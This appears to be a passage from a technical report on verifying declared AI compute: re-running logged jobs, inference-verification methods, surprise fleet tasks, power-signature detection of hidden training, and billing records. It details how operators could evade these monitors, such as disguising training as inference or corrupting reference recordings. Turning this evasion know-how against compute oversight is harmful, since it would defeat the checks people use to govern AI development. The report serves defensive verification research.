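A verifier can also check reported token counts against the most the hardware could generate. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a 70-billion-parameter model needs about 140 billion operations per token. A server with eight A100s has a combined 16-bit peak of 2,496 trillion operations a second, so it cannot generate more than about 17,800 tokens a second, or 46 billion a month. Real services are much slower, so a verifier could set a tighter limit by timing the same model on the same kind of server. These limits are useful for detecting decoys because their operators have a reason to exaggerate token counts. They would not detect an operator that hides computing by leaving jobs out of the log.

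### Re-running a sample of logged jobs

A log that is consistent with the chip fleet and the meter readings could still be fabricated. The most direct test is to rerun some of the jobs. The operator first commits to the log by handing over a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits an entry. The verifier then picks jobs at random, obtains the model, inputs and settings for each, runs them on its own chips and compares the outputs. The hash comes first because an operator who knew the selection in advance could prepare only those jobs.

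The formula for opening boxes at random, 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ, also gives the chance that re-running *n* jobs catches at least one false job. If 5% of the jobs are false, re-running 60 gives about a 95% chance of catching one. If each sample is an hour of work on an eight-chip server, the 60 samples take 480 chip-hours, less than 0.01% of the example site's month. A clean result doesn't rule out deception on a smaller scale, and 5% of the site's capacity is 400 chips. The verifier has to re-run about 300 jobs to be equally confident that less than 1% are false.

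These percentages refer to jobs, and a single large job can use more computing time than thousands of small ones. Suppose a log lists 10,000 jobs, and the one false entry is a training run that accounts for 90% of the chip-hours. Picking 60 jobs at random would find it only 0.6% of the time. The verifier should instead pick random chip-hours and re-run whatever the log lists for them, because about 90% of those picks would land on the false run. If the operator saves copies of the model during training, the verifier can start from one copy and check whether it arrives close to the next, without repeating the whole run.

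**Even honest jobs sometimes fail to repeat exactly.** Computers round off when they add numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and a GPU's order depends on what else it is processing. Occasionally the difference is enough to change a word, which then changes the text that follows. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), 16 of 20 repeated runs of a fixed model on the same input matched token for token. If one honest job in five failed to match, a verifier that required exact matches would wrongly reject about 12 of its 60 samples.

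Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, found a way to tolerate these differences without accepting everything. A language model gives each possible next token a score, and the software usually adds some random noise before it picks the highest. If the verifier knows the seed that generated the noise, it can reproduce the noise exactly:

total score = model's score + temperature × noise

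The verifier works out which token it would have picked and how far the operator's token falls below it in total score. Small gaps are normal and come from rounding, but large or frequent gaps suggest that something else produced the text. The verifier sets the limit for acceptable gaps by first measuring them in runs it knows to be genuine.

In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Where tokens differed, there were usually only two or three plausible alternatives. After 300 tokens, the method could tell a model from a version compressed to 4-bit numbers almost perfectly. It was less sensitive when the honest runs came from a mix of GPU models, which widened the normal gaps.

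Checking text is also faster than producing it. A model has to generate tokens one at a time, but a verifier already has the whole text and can score every position in a single pass. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that checking is often three to five times faster. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) uses the same single-pass check to look for stolen model parameters hidden in a model's replies. Every mismatched token is a place to hide that data, but a verifier looking for decoys can be less strict about a few mismatches.

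Both papers are about inference that really took place. *DiFR* is mainly meant to catch providers who sell one model and secretly serve a cheaper one. A decoy operator could cheat in a similar way, by running a small model and logging a large one to exaggerate its computing. But some of the faster checks don't suit decoys. In one, the operator records compact fingerprints of a model's internal calculations. Karvonen and colleagues could spot a 4-bit model from the fingerprints of just two tokens, but they point out that a matching fingerprint shows only that the text and the calculation are consistent. The operator could have passed any text through the model once and recorded the result, which takes much less time than generating the text.

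Cryptographic proofs could in principle replace re-running, but they are still too slow to cover a fleet's ordinary work. The method in *Seal, Then Sample* took about 13.9 hours for one inference by a 70-billion-parameter model, even though it proved only five of the 163 chunks it divided the calculation into.

Re-running also requires the customer's models and data, which the verifier may not get. A cloud company that rents out whole servers often has no copy of them, and honest customers have good reasons not to hand them over. Sham customers might well be more cooperative, so a refusal is poor evidence of a decoy. A scheme that depends on re-running therefore needs a place to do it that both the customer and the verifier trust.

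Even a perfect match doesn't show which chips did the work. If an operator has moved its chips abroad, those chips are presumably busy. The operator could record their jobs in the approved site's log, and every sample would match because the jobs are real.

### Surprise tasks for the whole fleet

To find out whether the declared chips are available now, the verifier can send them all a new task at the same moment, with a deadline. If the tasks were staggered, a few working servers could answer for the rest in turn. Suppose each of the 8,000 declared chips should finish its task in 10 seconds. If only 5,000 are available, they need at least 16 seconds to finish all the tasks, so a 12-second deadline would expose the shortage. Electric heaters could help an operator pass a full-load test that uses a power meter, but they wouldn't help here because they can't compute the answers.

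Multiplying large matrices is a good task because it uses the circuits that do most AI computation, and checking the answer takes little computation. The verifier multiplies a random list of numbers by the original matrices in turn, multiplies the same list by the claimed product, and compares the results. For the 32,768-by-32,768 matrices that Monfared and colleagues used, five such checks take about 2,000 times fewer operations than the multiplication itself.

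Monfared and colleagues tried this and three other kinds of challenge on Nvidia's T4 and H100, assuming that neither the chip nor its host computer could be trusted. One of the others tests memory: the verifier places 60 GB of random data in an H100's memory and later, at an unpredictable moment, requests a calculation that depends on it. The answer took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the host computer's memory. This delay is large enough to detect over a network, but the data fills three-quarters of an 80 GB chip's memory, so the test is practical only for chips that are otherwise mostly idle.

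Monfared and colleagues present these timings as indicators of use, not proof, and they set no formal thresholds and report no error rates. They focus mainly on undeclared work, since a chip that is secretly running a language model takes longer to answer. A verifier looking for decoys could use the same timings to check chips that an operator declares fully busy. Such a chip should be slow to answer, so a quick reply suggests that it was idle. This would be weak evidence, because an honest operator might pause a customer's job to meet the deadline.

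The replies don't show where the work was done either. Monfared and colleagues describe a numerical fingerprint that identifies the model of GPU but cannot distinguish two chips of the same model. A matching chip in another country could do the task, and the extra network delay would be too small to notice in a ten-second calculation. The verifier should watch the declared site's power during the task. If correct answers arrive but the trusted meter shows no rise in power, the work took place somewhere else.

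A fleet that sits idle will pass every surprise task, and will probably finish faster than a genuine fleet that is serving customers. A ten-second task every week covers less than nine minutes of the year. More frequent tasks make it harder to lend the chips out between tests, but they take capacity away from real work and still measure only what the chips could do.

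## Telling real work from synthetic load by its power pattern

A power meter can record a chip's power draw all year without taking capacity away from customers. If it takes readings often enough, it captures the average power and how the power rises and falls, which differs between training, inference and idling. Three studies from autumn 2026 use these patterns to look for hidden training, so their results need some care when used to judge whether an operator is faking work.

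### Why different work has different rhythms

Training repeats the same cycle. In the forward pass, the chips run the model on a batch of examples. In the backward pass, they work out how to adjust each parameter, and the optimizer update then makes the adjustments. Large training jobs also pause in every cycle while the chips exchange data.

A GPU can draw close to its rated power while it computes and close to idle power while it communicates, according to *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025), a paper by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia. In a large job on H100 racks, most of the variation was between 0.2 and 3 Hz (cycles per second). *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) reports that the high-power phase typically fills 55–80% of each cycle. Because the chips all pause together, their power swings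 add up. *EasyRider* (2026) gives the example of a job on 50,000 GPUs that might draw 35 MW while it computes and 7 MW while it communicates.

In the first phase of inference, prefill, the chip processes a user's whole prompt at once in a short burst of heavy arithmetic. In the second, decode, it generates the answer one token at a time and spends most of its time waiting for memory. A busy service adds and drops requests at every step, so its workload keeps changing and its power draw varies without a regular rhythm. The swings may also be smaller because inference can run on smaller groups of synchronized servers, as *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) points out.

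An idle chip draws a low, nearly constant current. A chip that repeatedly multiplies the same large matrices draws much more, but its current is also nearly constant because the program has no optimizer update and never pauses to wait for other chips.

### How fast the meter has to be

A meter needs at least two readings per cycle to follow a rhythm, so a one-second training cycle requires at least two readings a second. Averaging each reading over one second hides the rhythm, because every reading then covers the high and low phases of a whole cycle and comes out about the same.

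| Where the meter is | What its readings can reveal | Readings needed |
|---|---|---|
| One GPU's supply cable | Phases of work within the chip; whether the work is AI at all | Tens of thousands a second |
| A rack's supply | The shared pauses of a large training job, and perhaps faster ripples | 2 a second for the pauses, 60 for ripples of up to 30 Hz |
| The facility's supply | The shared pauses, if one job dominates the site | 2 a second, each averaged over half a second or less |
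| The utility's billing meter | Average power only | One every 15 minutes or every hour |

The row for racks is an estimate, because none of the three studies used a rack meter. For the 5–30 Hz ripples within the high-power phase, it relies on *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads*. Very brief spikes probably don't reach a rack meter, because engineers usually design racks so that their power supplies absorb peaks lasting up to about 50 milliseconds, as Choukse and colleagues note.

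The operator's own facility meters may be too slow to follow a one-second cycle. Ardestani and colleagues report that the monitoring system at Meta's 150 MW data center polls critical power equipment every three seconds at best. That is fast enough for protecting circuit breakers, but a verifier would need to install a faster meter.

A probe on a single GPU measures power in finer detail than a facility meter, but it can miss the training cycle, which is the most visible pattern at a facility. Kimpson and colleagues found that the cycle changed a single A100's draw of about 370 W by only a few watts, because a chip training alone doesn't have to wait for others. Single-GPU results therefore don't show what a facility meter would record.

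### Recognizing work from one GPU's current

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a Rogowski coil around the supply cables of one Nvidia H200 and took about 10 million readings a second. The coil is a loop of wire that picks up the magnetic field of a changing current. It does not respond to changes slower than 34 Hz, so it cannot measure average power.

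The 930 ordinary recordings last five seconds each. Of these, 680 come from 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each recorded during inference and three kinds of training. The other 250 come from 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle chip, several forms of matrix multiplication, sorting and Fourier transforms.

Gargiulo and Kulp used a classifier with two stages, each built from many decision trees. The first stage decides whether a recording contains AI work, and the second decides whether that work is training or inference. Both use 30 features of the signal's shape, such as the share of its power in each frequency band, none of which depends on how large the current is. The classifier was right 97% of the time on models it had not seen before, compared with 55% for always guessing "training".

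The optimizer update is the clearest sign of training. Memory speed limits the update more than arithmetic does, so the current is quieter then than during the forward and backward passes. Almost all the useful signal lies below 20 kHz, and cutting the sampling rate to 38,000 readings a second lowered accuracy only to 94.6%. A verifier could therefore use much cheaper equipment than Gargiulo and Kulp did.

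Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings of training in disguise. The disguises split the update into small pieces, throttled the chip, mixed training with inference, or mixed inference with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains only a small set of added parameters. For each of the first three disguises, the classifier caught at least 99% of runs after learning only from the other disguises. It caught only 48–88% of the LoRA runs mixed with inference, because the update took up about 1% of each recording. Adding a rule that detects the brief dip in current during an update raised that to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28–69% for the four models whose speeds are listed.

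All these disguises make training look like inference. The first stage matters more for decoys, because it separates matrix multiplication and other non-AI programs from AI work. But no one in the experiment tried to make a useless program resemble AI, so the 97% is probably much too optimistic against a determined decoy operator. The "inference" in the recordings was also all prefill. A real chat service spends much of its time on decode, so a decoy detector would have to be trained on decode as well.

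### Following a rhythm that drifts

The second study, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, deals with the facility meter. Kimpson and colleagues simulated a site where one large job, either training or inference, uses most of the power while eight small training jobs run in the background.

A training run's cycle varies in frequency because every chip waits for the slowest one, so an overheating GPU or a congested network link can slow the whole run for seconds to hours. In the simulation, a simple search for a fixed frequency found 98% of steady runs but only 23% of those whose frequency wandered by 0.4 Hz.

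Kimpson and colleagues instead used a line tracker, a method that sonar operators and gravitational-wave researchers also use to follow faint signals. It works in four steps:

1. Divide five minutes of power readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
2. In each frame, measure how strongly the power varies at each of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz.
3. Divide each strength by the frame's median strength and take the logarithm. The result, called the contrast, is high when one frequency stands out.
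4. Find the path through the frames, with one frequency per frame, that has the highest score.

The score is

score = (sum of contrasts along the path − number of frequency steps moved) ÷ number of frames

Each 0.0625 Hz step subtracts one unit of contrast from a path's total. A path that follows a strong, slowly drifting rhythm takes few steps and has high contrast in every frame. Inference also produces random peaks, but the steps needed to jump between them subtract much of the contrast they add.

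There are about 10⁴⁹ possible paths, far too many to test one by one. At each frame, the tracker keeps only the best path to each frequency. If two paths arrive at 1 Hz in the tenth frame, the one with the lower score can be dropped, because any continuation would add the same amount to both scores. This cuts the search to fewer than 20,000 comparisons.

The tracker reports training when the score exceeds a threshold that only 1% of simulated inference recordings exceed. It detected every training run when the frequency drifted by up to 0.4 Hz, and 96% of them at the largest drift tested, 1.5 Hz. It detected only 33% with one reading per second, and 32% with readings averaged over one second.

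The most effective way to hide from the tracker was to vary the amount of work in each cycle, which hid 73% of five-minute recordings. Over a full day, the tracker still detected 87% of runs that used this method. In small-scale training on a real chip, the method also needed 93% more computing to reach the same result.

The simulated training is based on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues built the inference model themselves and have not compared it with real power recordings. The 1% false-alarm rate therefore applies to their simulated facility, and a real facility might behave differently.

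The study also leaves out loads that deliberately imitate training, on the reasonable ground that an operator gains nothing by manufacturing evidence of what it is hiding. A decoy operator who has declared a training run wants exactly that evidence. An appendix gives some idea of what would happen. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that do not train a model:

- training that discards every update;
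- the calculation of adjustments that nobody applies;
- a non-AI program with a similar cycle;
- a power controller that switches on and off;
- inference requests that arrive in regular waves.

Three classifiers, which combined features of the power pattern, labelled all five as training in at least 97% of recordings. A training rhythm is therefore weak evidence that a declared training run is real. Its absence is more informative, because a synchronized run on tens of thousands of chips should normally produce that rhythm.

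### Flagging whatever differs from the declaration

A classifier may fail on types of work missing from the examples it learned from. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this by fitting Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier to their published recordings and applying it to new ones from an H200. The version fitted with examples of disguised training labelled every prefill recording as training. The version fitted without them accepted most prefill recordings but completely missed one form of hidden training.

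Kimpson instead proposes a signature check. The verifier records the chip while it does the declared work, fits a model to those recordings, and flags anything that looks different. The verifier doesn't need examples of hidden training or have to guess how an operator might disguise it.

The experiment used one H200 and a small language model with 168 million parameters. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of supply current at about 200,000 readings a second and divided it into five-second windows, each described by 25 features. The signature check is an isolation forest, a model that repeatedly splits the data at random values of random features. An unusual window has few close neighbours, so it takes fewer splits to separate from the rest than a typical window does, which gives it a higher score.

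The check needs two sets of recordings of the declared work, one to train the forest and one to set the threshold. Kimpson placed the threshold at the score that 5% of the windows in the second set exceed. The alarm starts when three of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold. A single high score is not enough, because short disturbances happen in honest work too.

Kimpson trained the forest on decode, prefill and idling, and ran it on a separate day's recordings. Those recordings contained 188 usable episodes of training hidden inside declared inference, each lasting between 5 seconds and 4 minutes. The check detected all of them, with a median delay of 3 seconds, although 47 began while an alarm was already on. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. Only 29 minutes of that work was inference, and the rest was idling, so the false-alarm rate for a busy service is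 very uncertain.

### When the reference recording is wrong

The signature check depends entirely on the recordings of declared work, which Kimpson calls the reference. If an inspector forgets to record one kind of declared work, the check usually raises constant alarms when that work runs. The alarms are annoying, but they make it obvious that something is wrong.

Other mistakes are harder to notice. In one test, Kimpson trained the forest only on decode but used both decode and idling to set the threshold. The forest scored idling as so unusual that the threshold rose above the scores of hidden training. The check then missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms on declared work, so an inspector who looked only at the alarm log would have thought it was working.

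An operator could cause the same failure by training during the reference recording. Adding 18 windows of training to the 340 that set the threshold completely hid one training run. Signatures also change from day to day. In a rough test, a reference from a single session flagged 29% of decode windows from other days, compared with 11% from the rest of its own run.

Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recording, spread it over several sessions, and regularly run known training to confirm that the alarm still works. The known training should resemble hidden training as closely as possible, because in the test with 18 added windows, the check still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training but missed the hidden run.

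### What the signature check can do for decoys

Of the three methods, the signature check transfers best to detecting decoys because it tests whether a chip is doing its declared work. Kimpson's test day included 57 minutes of undeclared non-AI programs: large matrix multiplications, programs that mostly move data in memory, and "periodic decoys" with a regular cycle. The check's alarm was on for 99.8% of that time. A classifier built to recognize AI training correctly raised no alarms, since none of the programs were training, but it would have missed a decoy.

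This is the best evidence so far that a probe can distinguish a stress-test program from the AI work it is supposed to replace, but the margin is thin. The non-AI windows scored between 0.66 and 0.71, against a threshold of 0.629, and a few declared windows scored as high as 0.68. None of these programs was designed to imitate the declared work, and one that was would presumably score lower.

A decoy check would need a different reference from the one that works for detecting hidden training. If the reference includes idling, the check never raises an alarm for an idle fleet, even when the operator has declared every chip busy. When Kimpson used decode alone for both parts of the reference, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. Kimpson counts this as a failure because idling was allowed, but the alarm would be correct for an operator who claims to be serving customers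 around the clock.

The verifier could keep a reference for each kind of declared work and use the workload log to choose between them. If the log listed decode at a given time, the current at that time would have to match the decode reference. This is practical for a laboratory that runs a few large models. It would be much harder for a cloud company with hundreds of customers, since each new program could need a new recording, and the company may not know what its customers run.

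Decoys also make it easier to corrupt the reference. If an operator runs pointless work during the recording and calls it customer work, the check will accept that kind of work as real. Witnessing the recording doesn't solve this unless the inspector also knows what the chip is computing. Re-running some of the recorded jobs would help, as would running a known stress test afterwards to see whether the check flags it.

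### Honest operators also run useless work

Dummy calculations don't prove that an operator is cheating, since Meta's engineers and others run them to protect the grid from power swings. Swings are dangerous when they match a natural frequency of equipment such as long transmission lines or turbine shafts, because the resonance can build up large oscillations. Choukse and colleagues describe a case from January 2019, when power swings of about 200 MW at a faulty plant in Florida set off oscillations that stopped only after the plant was taken out of service. Large training jobs could produce bigger swings. Nvidia's *Power and Thermals*, a tuning guide for its GB200 systems, also warns of failures in transformers and backup power supplies.

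Grid operators may start to require data centers to smooth their power draw. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) cites reliability work that points to connection rules that limit how much a data center's load may oscillate. An honest data center operator might then have to smooth away the rhythm that a verifier wants to measure.

Some operators smooth their power with software. Choukse and colleagues built Firefly, which checks the GPU's activity every millisecond and starts matrix multiplications when activity drops. It slowed the real work by less than 5%. The dummy calculations at Meta's data center run continuously instead, and back off when their own instructions take longer than expected, which suggests that the real job needs the chip. Ardestani and colleagues report a slowdown of less than 3% and say that the method completely removed the training pulses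 from the site's power. *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes Oracle's own software method, which uses a millisecond-scale signal of GPU activity.

Newer chips can do the same without extra software. On the GB200, an operator can set a minimum power of up to 90% of the chip's rated limit. When the real work uses less, the chip draws extra power to make up the difference. Choukse and colleagues simulated this using a recording of a real training run and found that a 90% minimum increased energy use by 10.5%. The chip can also hold this minimum for a set time after work stops and then reduce its power gradually.

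Racks can also store energy. According to Nvidia's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI*, the power supplies in a GB300 rack hold 65 joules per GPU in capacitors, which charge when the chips need little power and discharge when they need more. That can supply 650 W per GPU for a tenth of a second. In a test with a language-model training run, these power supplies cut peak demand from the grid by 30% and removed most of the fast variation. Nvidia advertises 20 times more energy storage for its newer Vera Rubin racks. If the comparison is with the GB300, that would supply 650 W per GPU for two seconds, longer than a typical training cycle. The power supply proposed in *EasyRider* spreads sudden changes over 30 seconds or more.

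### Checking a claim that the load is for smoothing

If a site smooths its power draw well, a flat reading at the facility meter is no longer evidence against a declared training run. A decoy operator can also claim that useless arithmetic is there for smoothing. Nvidia's *Power Smoothing Information* lists the smoothing settings on Blackwell and newer chips. Anyone with administrator rights can change these settings, so the verifier should ask the operator to declare them and explain any later change.

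If batteries or capacitors smooth the power draw, moving the meter can recover the training rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues suggest placing it between the storage and the chips, where the swings are still present. Metering the storage equipment would also work, because it has to charge and discharge in time with the training. If the storage is inside the rack, as in the GB300, the meter has to be closer to the chips.

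Moving the meter doesn't help when the chip itself burns extra power to smooth its load. The verifier could instead ask the operator to turn off smoothing on one rack for a few minutes. If the rack is part of a large training run, its power should then swing with each cycle. A single rack is too small to disrupt the grid, so the operator would have little reason to refuse. No one appears to have tried this as a check for decoys.

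Smoothing fills gaps in real work, so it should use much less energy than the work does, as in the 10.5% simulation. An operator who attributes half of a site's energy to smoothing has not explained it adequately. Smoothing should also be brief. Nvidia's power burner, which keeps the GB300 drawing power when a job stops, tapers off if the job does not resume, so weeks of dummy work with no job in between are not smoothing.

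The GB200's power-smoothing hardware wears out with use, so Nvidia built in a lifetime counter, according to Choukse and colleagues. The counter may be useful to a verifier because a chip that had spent months burning power with this hardware would presumably have used up much more of that lifetime than one that had only filled brief gaps. The counter would not record dummy calculations that run as ordinary software, and the verifier would need some assurance that the operator had not altered the reading.

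### Heaters, stress tests and pointless requests

How much a power pattern can reveal depends on what produces the synthetic load. The crudest source is an electric heater, which can give a building the right average power. A steady heater lacks the rhythm of unsmoothed training, but the simulated power controller shows that switching a load on and off can make it pass for training at a facility meter. Probes on each server's power supply would still show that the servers were idle or missing, however much power the building used.

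A stress-test program needs real, working chips, so an operator can't use it to hide chips it has already moved, but could use it to make an idle fleet look busy. A steady stress test may be hard to distinguish from smoothed training at a facility meter. Results from Gargiulo and Kulp and from Kimpson suggest that a verifier measuring power on the chip's own supply has a good chance of recognizing the test, at least if the operator has not tailored the program to the check.

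A real model can also answer requests that nobody needs answered. The chip loads the same parameters, performs the same operations and draws the same current as it would for a paying customer, so there is no physical difference to detect. Kimpson and colleagues make the general argument for the case of training. A detector's result depends only on the power recording, so any detector will flag two loads equally often if their recordings have the same statistical pattern. Faster sampling doesn't help when the chip does identical work in both cases.

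Their example is a training run that performs every optimizer update and then discards the result. Kimpson later ran this kind of training on the H200. The signature check flagged every window, just as it did for training that kept its updates, so it detected that the chip was training but not that the training was worthless.

The timing of requests might still give a clue. People use chat services more at some hours than others, and a script that sends requests at exact intervals could leave an artificial rhythm. This is weak evidence against a careful operator, who can vary the timing of scripted requests, and an honest customer may also send large batches on a schedule. Whether a request served any purpose depends on who sent it and how they used the answer, and a power meter can't measure either.

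## Billing, customers and cloud revenue

Customers usually pay for computing they want, so payments are evidence that someone had a use for a chip's output. Cloud companies already keep most of the records this check needs. Ansari notes that their billing systems log chip-hours, the type of accelerator and how the chips are networked, and rates such monitoring as usable today. Billing records can help detect faked computing, but they do little to reveal hidden computing, because an operator who computes in secret has no reason to send an invoice for it.

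### From chip-hours to revenue

On-demand customers pay for each hour they use and can stop at any time. Reserved customers commit to a number of chips for months or years, usually at a lower hourly price. Some cloud companies run a model themselves and charge by the token, and many keep part of the fleet for their own projects, which earn nothing directly. For chips sold by the hour,

expected revenue = chips × hours × share sold × average price

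A fleet of 8,000 chips provides about 70 million chip-hours a year. If the company sells half of those hours at $2.50 each, it should earn about $88 million.

The same formula gives a rough revenue estimate for Megaspeed. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, relays reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. At $400,000 for a server with eight chips, $12 billion buys 240,000 chips. If half of that capacity were sold at $2.50 per chip-hour, it would earn $2.6 billion a year. The deals may not all have led to deliveries, and new chips take time to install, but a company with that many chips running should have substantial revenue somewhere.

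Revenue can also distinguish cases that look the same on an electricity meter. At the example site, an average of 6.5 MW fits either 8,000 chips that are busy half the time or 5,000 chips that are always busy, with 3,000 missing. If customers pay $2.50 for every hour a chip is busy, the full fleet earns $88 million a year and the depleted one earns $110 million. The depleted fleet earns more because none of its electricity goes to idle servers. But the operator could leave $22 million out of its accounts, so the comparison also needs records from the customers.

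Sales by the token are harder to convert. A server with eight A100s can produce at most about 17,800 tokens a second from a 70-billion-parameter model. If the company charges $0.50 per million tokens, each chip would earn $4 an hour at that speed. At a tenth of the speed, which may be closer to a real service, it would earn $0.40. The chips would be busy all the time in both cases, so a verifier needs the token counts and the model's measured speed to estimate what a busy chip should earn.

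### How much the price blurs the result

Rental prices vary widely even for one chip model. In 2025, the listed on-demand price of an H100 ranged from around $2 an hour at the cheapest providers to just over $6 at CoreWeave, a large GPU cloud company. Large customers also negotiate unpublished discounts. The table shows how much use of the 8,000-chip fleet $88 million a year would imply at different average prices.

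| Average price per chip-hour | Share of the full fleet sold | Fewest chips that could earn it |
|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | 83% | 6,700 |
| $2.00 | 63% | 5,000 |
| $2.50 | 50% | 4,000 |
| $4.00 | 31% | 2,500 |
| $6.00 | 21% | 1,700 |

A verifier who knows only the total revenue and a range of list prices can't tell a nearly full data center from one that has lost three-quarters of its chips. Invoices greatly reduce this uncertainty because they state the actual price. If the invoices show an average price of $2.50 and the customers confirm it, at least 4,000 chips must have been available for sale, provided the operator did not rent them from someone else. Cloud companies resell each other's capacity, so the verifier should also check what the operator buys.

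Long contracts lock in old prices, so a customer who signed when chips were scarce may still be paying twice the current rate. A verifier should therefore use the price on the day of signing. A contract's headline value is even less informative. *Who Owns What Inside an AI Data Center (And How to Tell)* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Meta agreed in March 2026 to buy $12 billion of AI computing from the cloud company Nebius. At $2.50 an hour per chip, that would pay for 4.8 billion chip-hours, about what 110,000 chips provide in five years. At $5, it would pay for half as many chip-hours.

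The company that owns the building may not be the one that earns the computing revenue. Global Data Center Hub points out that the power supply, building, machines and computing service can each have a different owner. A landlord who rents space and power to a cloud company earns rent and has no chip-hours to sell. The verifier therefore has to find the company that bills for computing before comparing that company's revenue with the register.

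### Paid for but unused, and used but unpaid

A customer that reserves chips pays for them whether or not it uses them. If it reserves 4,000 chips at $2 per chip per hour, the operator earns about $70 million a year even if the customer never starts a job. Reserved chips may sit idle because the customer reserved enough for its busiest week, fell behind on a project, or wanted to be sure of having chips during a shortage. An operator can therefore earn real revenue from chips that draw only idle power.

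Sometimes a cloud company's customer also supplies its chips. In September 2025, Nvidia, which owned part of CoreWeave, agreed to buy any capacity CoreWeave could not sell to others, under an order initially worth $6.3 billion. The companies announced the deal. An arrangement like this produces real revenue from chips that may have no outside user.

For reserved capacity, the verifier should compare the hours each customer bought with the hours it used. A gap in one month means little, but a customer that has paid millions of dollars over a year for chips it has not used should be able to explain why. The explanation is more credible if the customer has tried to resell the capacity or renegotiate the contract.

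Payments and work can also fall in different months or years. A customer might pay the whole $70 million in January, while the operator records it as revenue over the year at $5.8 million a month. Comparing January's bank receipts with January's electricity use would make a legitimate site look fraudulent.

Chips that a company uses itself pose the opposite problem, because they can be fully busy without producing a customer invoice. The company may charge its own research department for the hours, but it writes both sides of that record. Revenue from the finished model is weak evidence of chip use, because one training run can support years of sales and many runs produce nothing that reaches the market. For these chips, the verifier has to rely on power readings and job logs.

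An operator that sells some of its capacity and keeps the rest can hide idle chips by claiming that every unsold hour went to internal research. One remedy is for the operator to declare in advance which chips are for sale. If it lists 6,000 chips as commercial and 2,000 as internal, it can't easily explain poor sales later by saying that 5,000 were doing research. It should be able to move chips between the groups, as long as it reports each move when it happens.

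### Which records outsiders hold

An invoice from the operator is a claim. It becomes better evidence when somebody with different interests holds a matching record.

| Record | Who else holds a copy | What it can show | Main weakness against decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices and usage bills | The customer | Hours sold and the price | A sham customer's copy will match |
| Bank receipts | The operator's bank and the customer's | That money arrived, and from whom | The money can go back by another route |
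| Customers' own accounts | The customer and its auditor | Whether the customer recorded the same expense | Small private companies may publish nothing |
| Tax filings | The tax authority | The revenue the operator declared | Usually confidential, and often only a yearly total |
| Network traffic | Telecom carriers | That data went in and out, and where it went | Traffic is a poor guide to the amount of computing |
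| Repairs and support | The chipmaker and server maker | That parts fail as they do at a working site | Some operators do their own repairs |
| Payroll | The tax or social-insurance office | That somebody runs the site | A large site needs few people |

Tax records are especially useful where the country has a value-added tax. The seller reports the tax it charged, and a business customer claims the same tax back, so the tax office has records from both parties to a domestic sale. Inflating revenue also tends to increase the seller's tax bill. However, a foreign verifier would need the tax authority's help, and many countries forbid their tax offices to share this information.

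Low network traffic is weak evidence of a decoy, because text is very compact. If each of the site's 1,000 servers produced 46 billion tokens a month, the most that eight A100s could generate with a 70-billion-parameter model, the whole site would send out 184 terabytes a month at four bytes a token. That averages less than 0.6 gigabits a second, about what a good home fibre connection can carry. A total absence of traffic, however, is strong evidence against a claim to serve the public. The carriers' records may be more useful for locating customers, although a customer can route its traffic through another country.

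Repair records can also help detect decoys. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it logged 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days and attributed more than half of them to the GPUs. A fleet of 8,000 chips that failed at the same rate would have nearly four interruptions a day. Many interruptions need only a restart, but some lead to replacement parts, and the manufacturer knows which sites have asked for them. It would be very unusual for a site to run at full load for a year without a warranty claim. Because synthetic load also wears chips out, repair records mainly help detect idle chips, stripped boards and dummies.

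### Sham customers and circular payments

A sham customer breaks the usual link between payment and use. The operator and customer agree on a contract, the customer pays its invoices on time, and nobody needs the computing. The money may come from the operator itself. For example, the operator pays a company for "consulting", that company lends to a second one, and the second rents GPUs from the operator. Each bank transfer is real, and each company's accounts can be correct on their own. (The operator loses fees and taxes on every trip around the circle.)

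A verifier should ask for records of the operator's outgoing payments as well as its incoming ones, because looking at them together can reveal circular payments. Suppose the operator reports $88 million in revenue and pays $80 million to companies with ties to its customers. Only $8 million has clearly come from outside. Circular payments don't prove deception, since suppliers openly invest in their customers, as Nvidia did with CoreWeave. But the ties should at least appear in the accounts, and the customer should have a use for the chips.

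Auditors look for related companies by tracing ownership from the company on the contract to its parent, and then to the people who ultimately own or control it. A common warning sign is that several supposedly unrelated customers share a director, address or phone number. Ansari describes similar "know your customer" (KYC) checks for computing, in which a provider verifies the customer's identity, owners, key personnel and stated purpose.

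Auditors also consider whether the purchase makes commercial sense. A company with two employees and no product should not need 2,000 GPUs. A start-up that has not released anything might need them, but it will normally have investors, engineers and some unfinished work to show. The verifier could ask for a copy or a demonstration of the model that the rented chips helped train.

To choose which customers to investigate, auditors often sample dollars rather than invoices, for the same reason that a verifier should sample chip-hours rather than jobs. If a fifth of the revenue is sham, a random sample of 14 dollars has about a 96% chance of including some of it. This works only if the follow-up can recognize a sham. Asking the customer to confirm an invoice isn't enough, because a sham customer will confirm it. The verifier has to go at least one step further, to the customer's own customers,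 investors or staff, who have less reason to take part in the deception.

### How the confirmations at Wirecard failed

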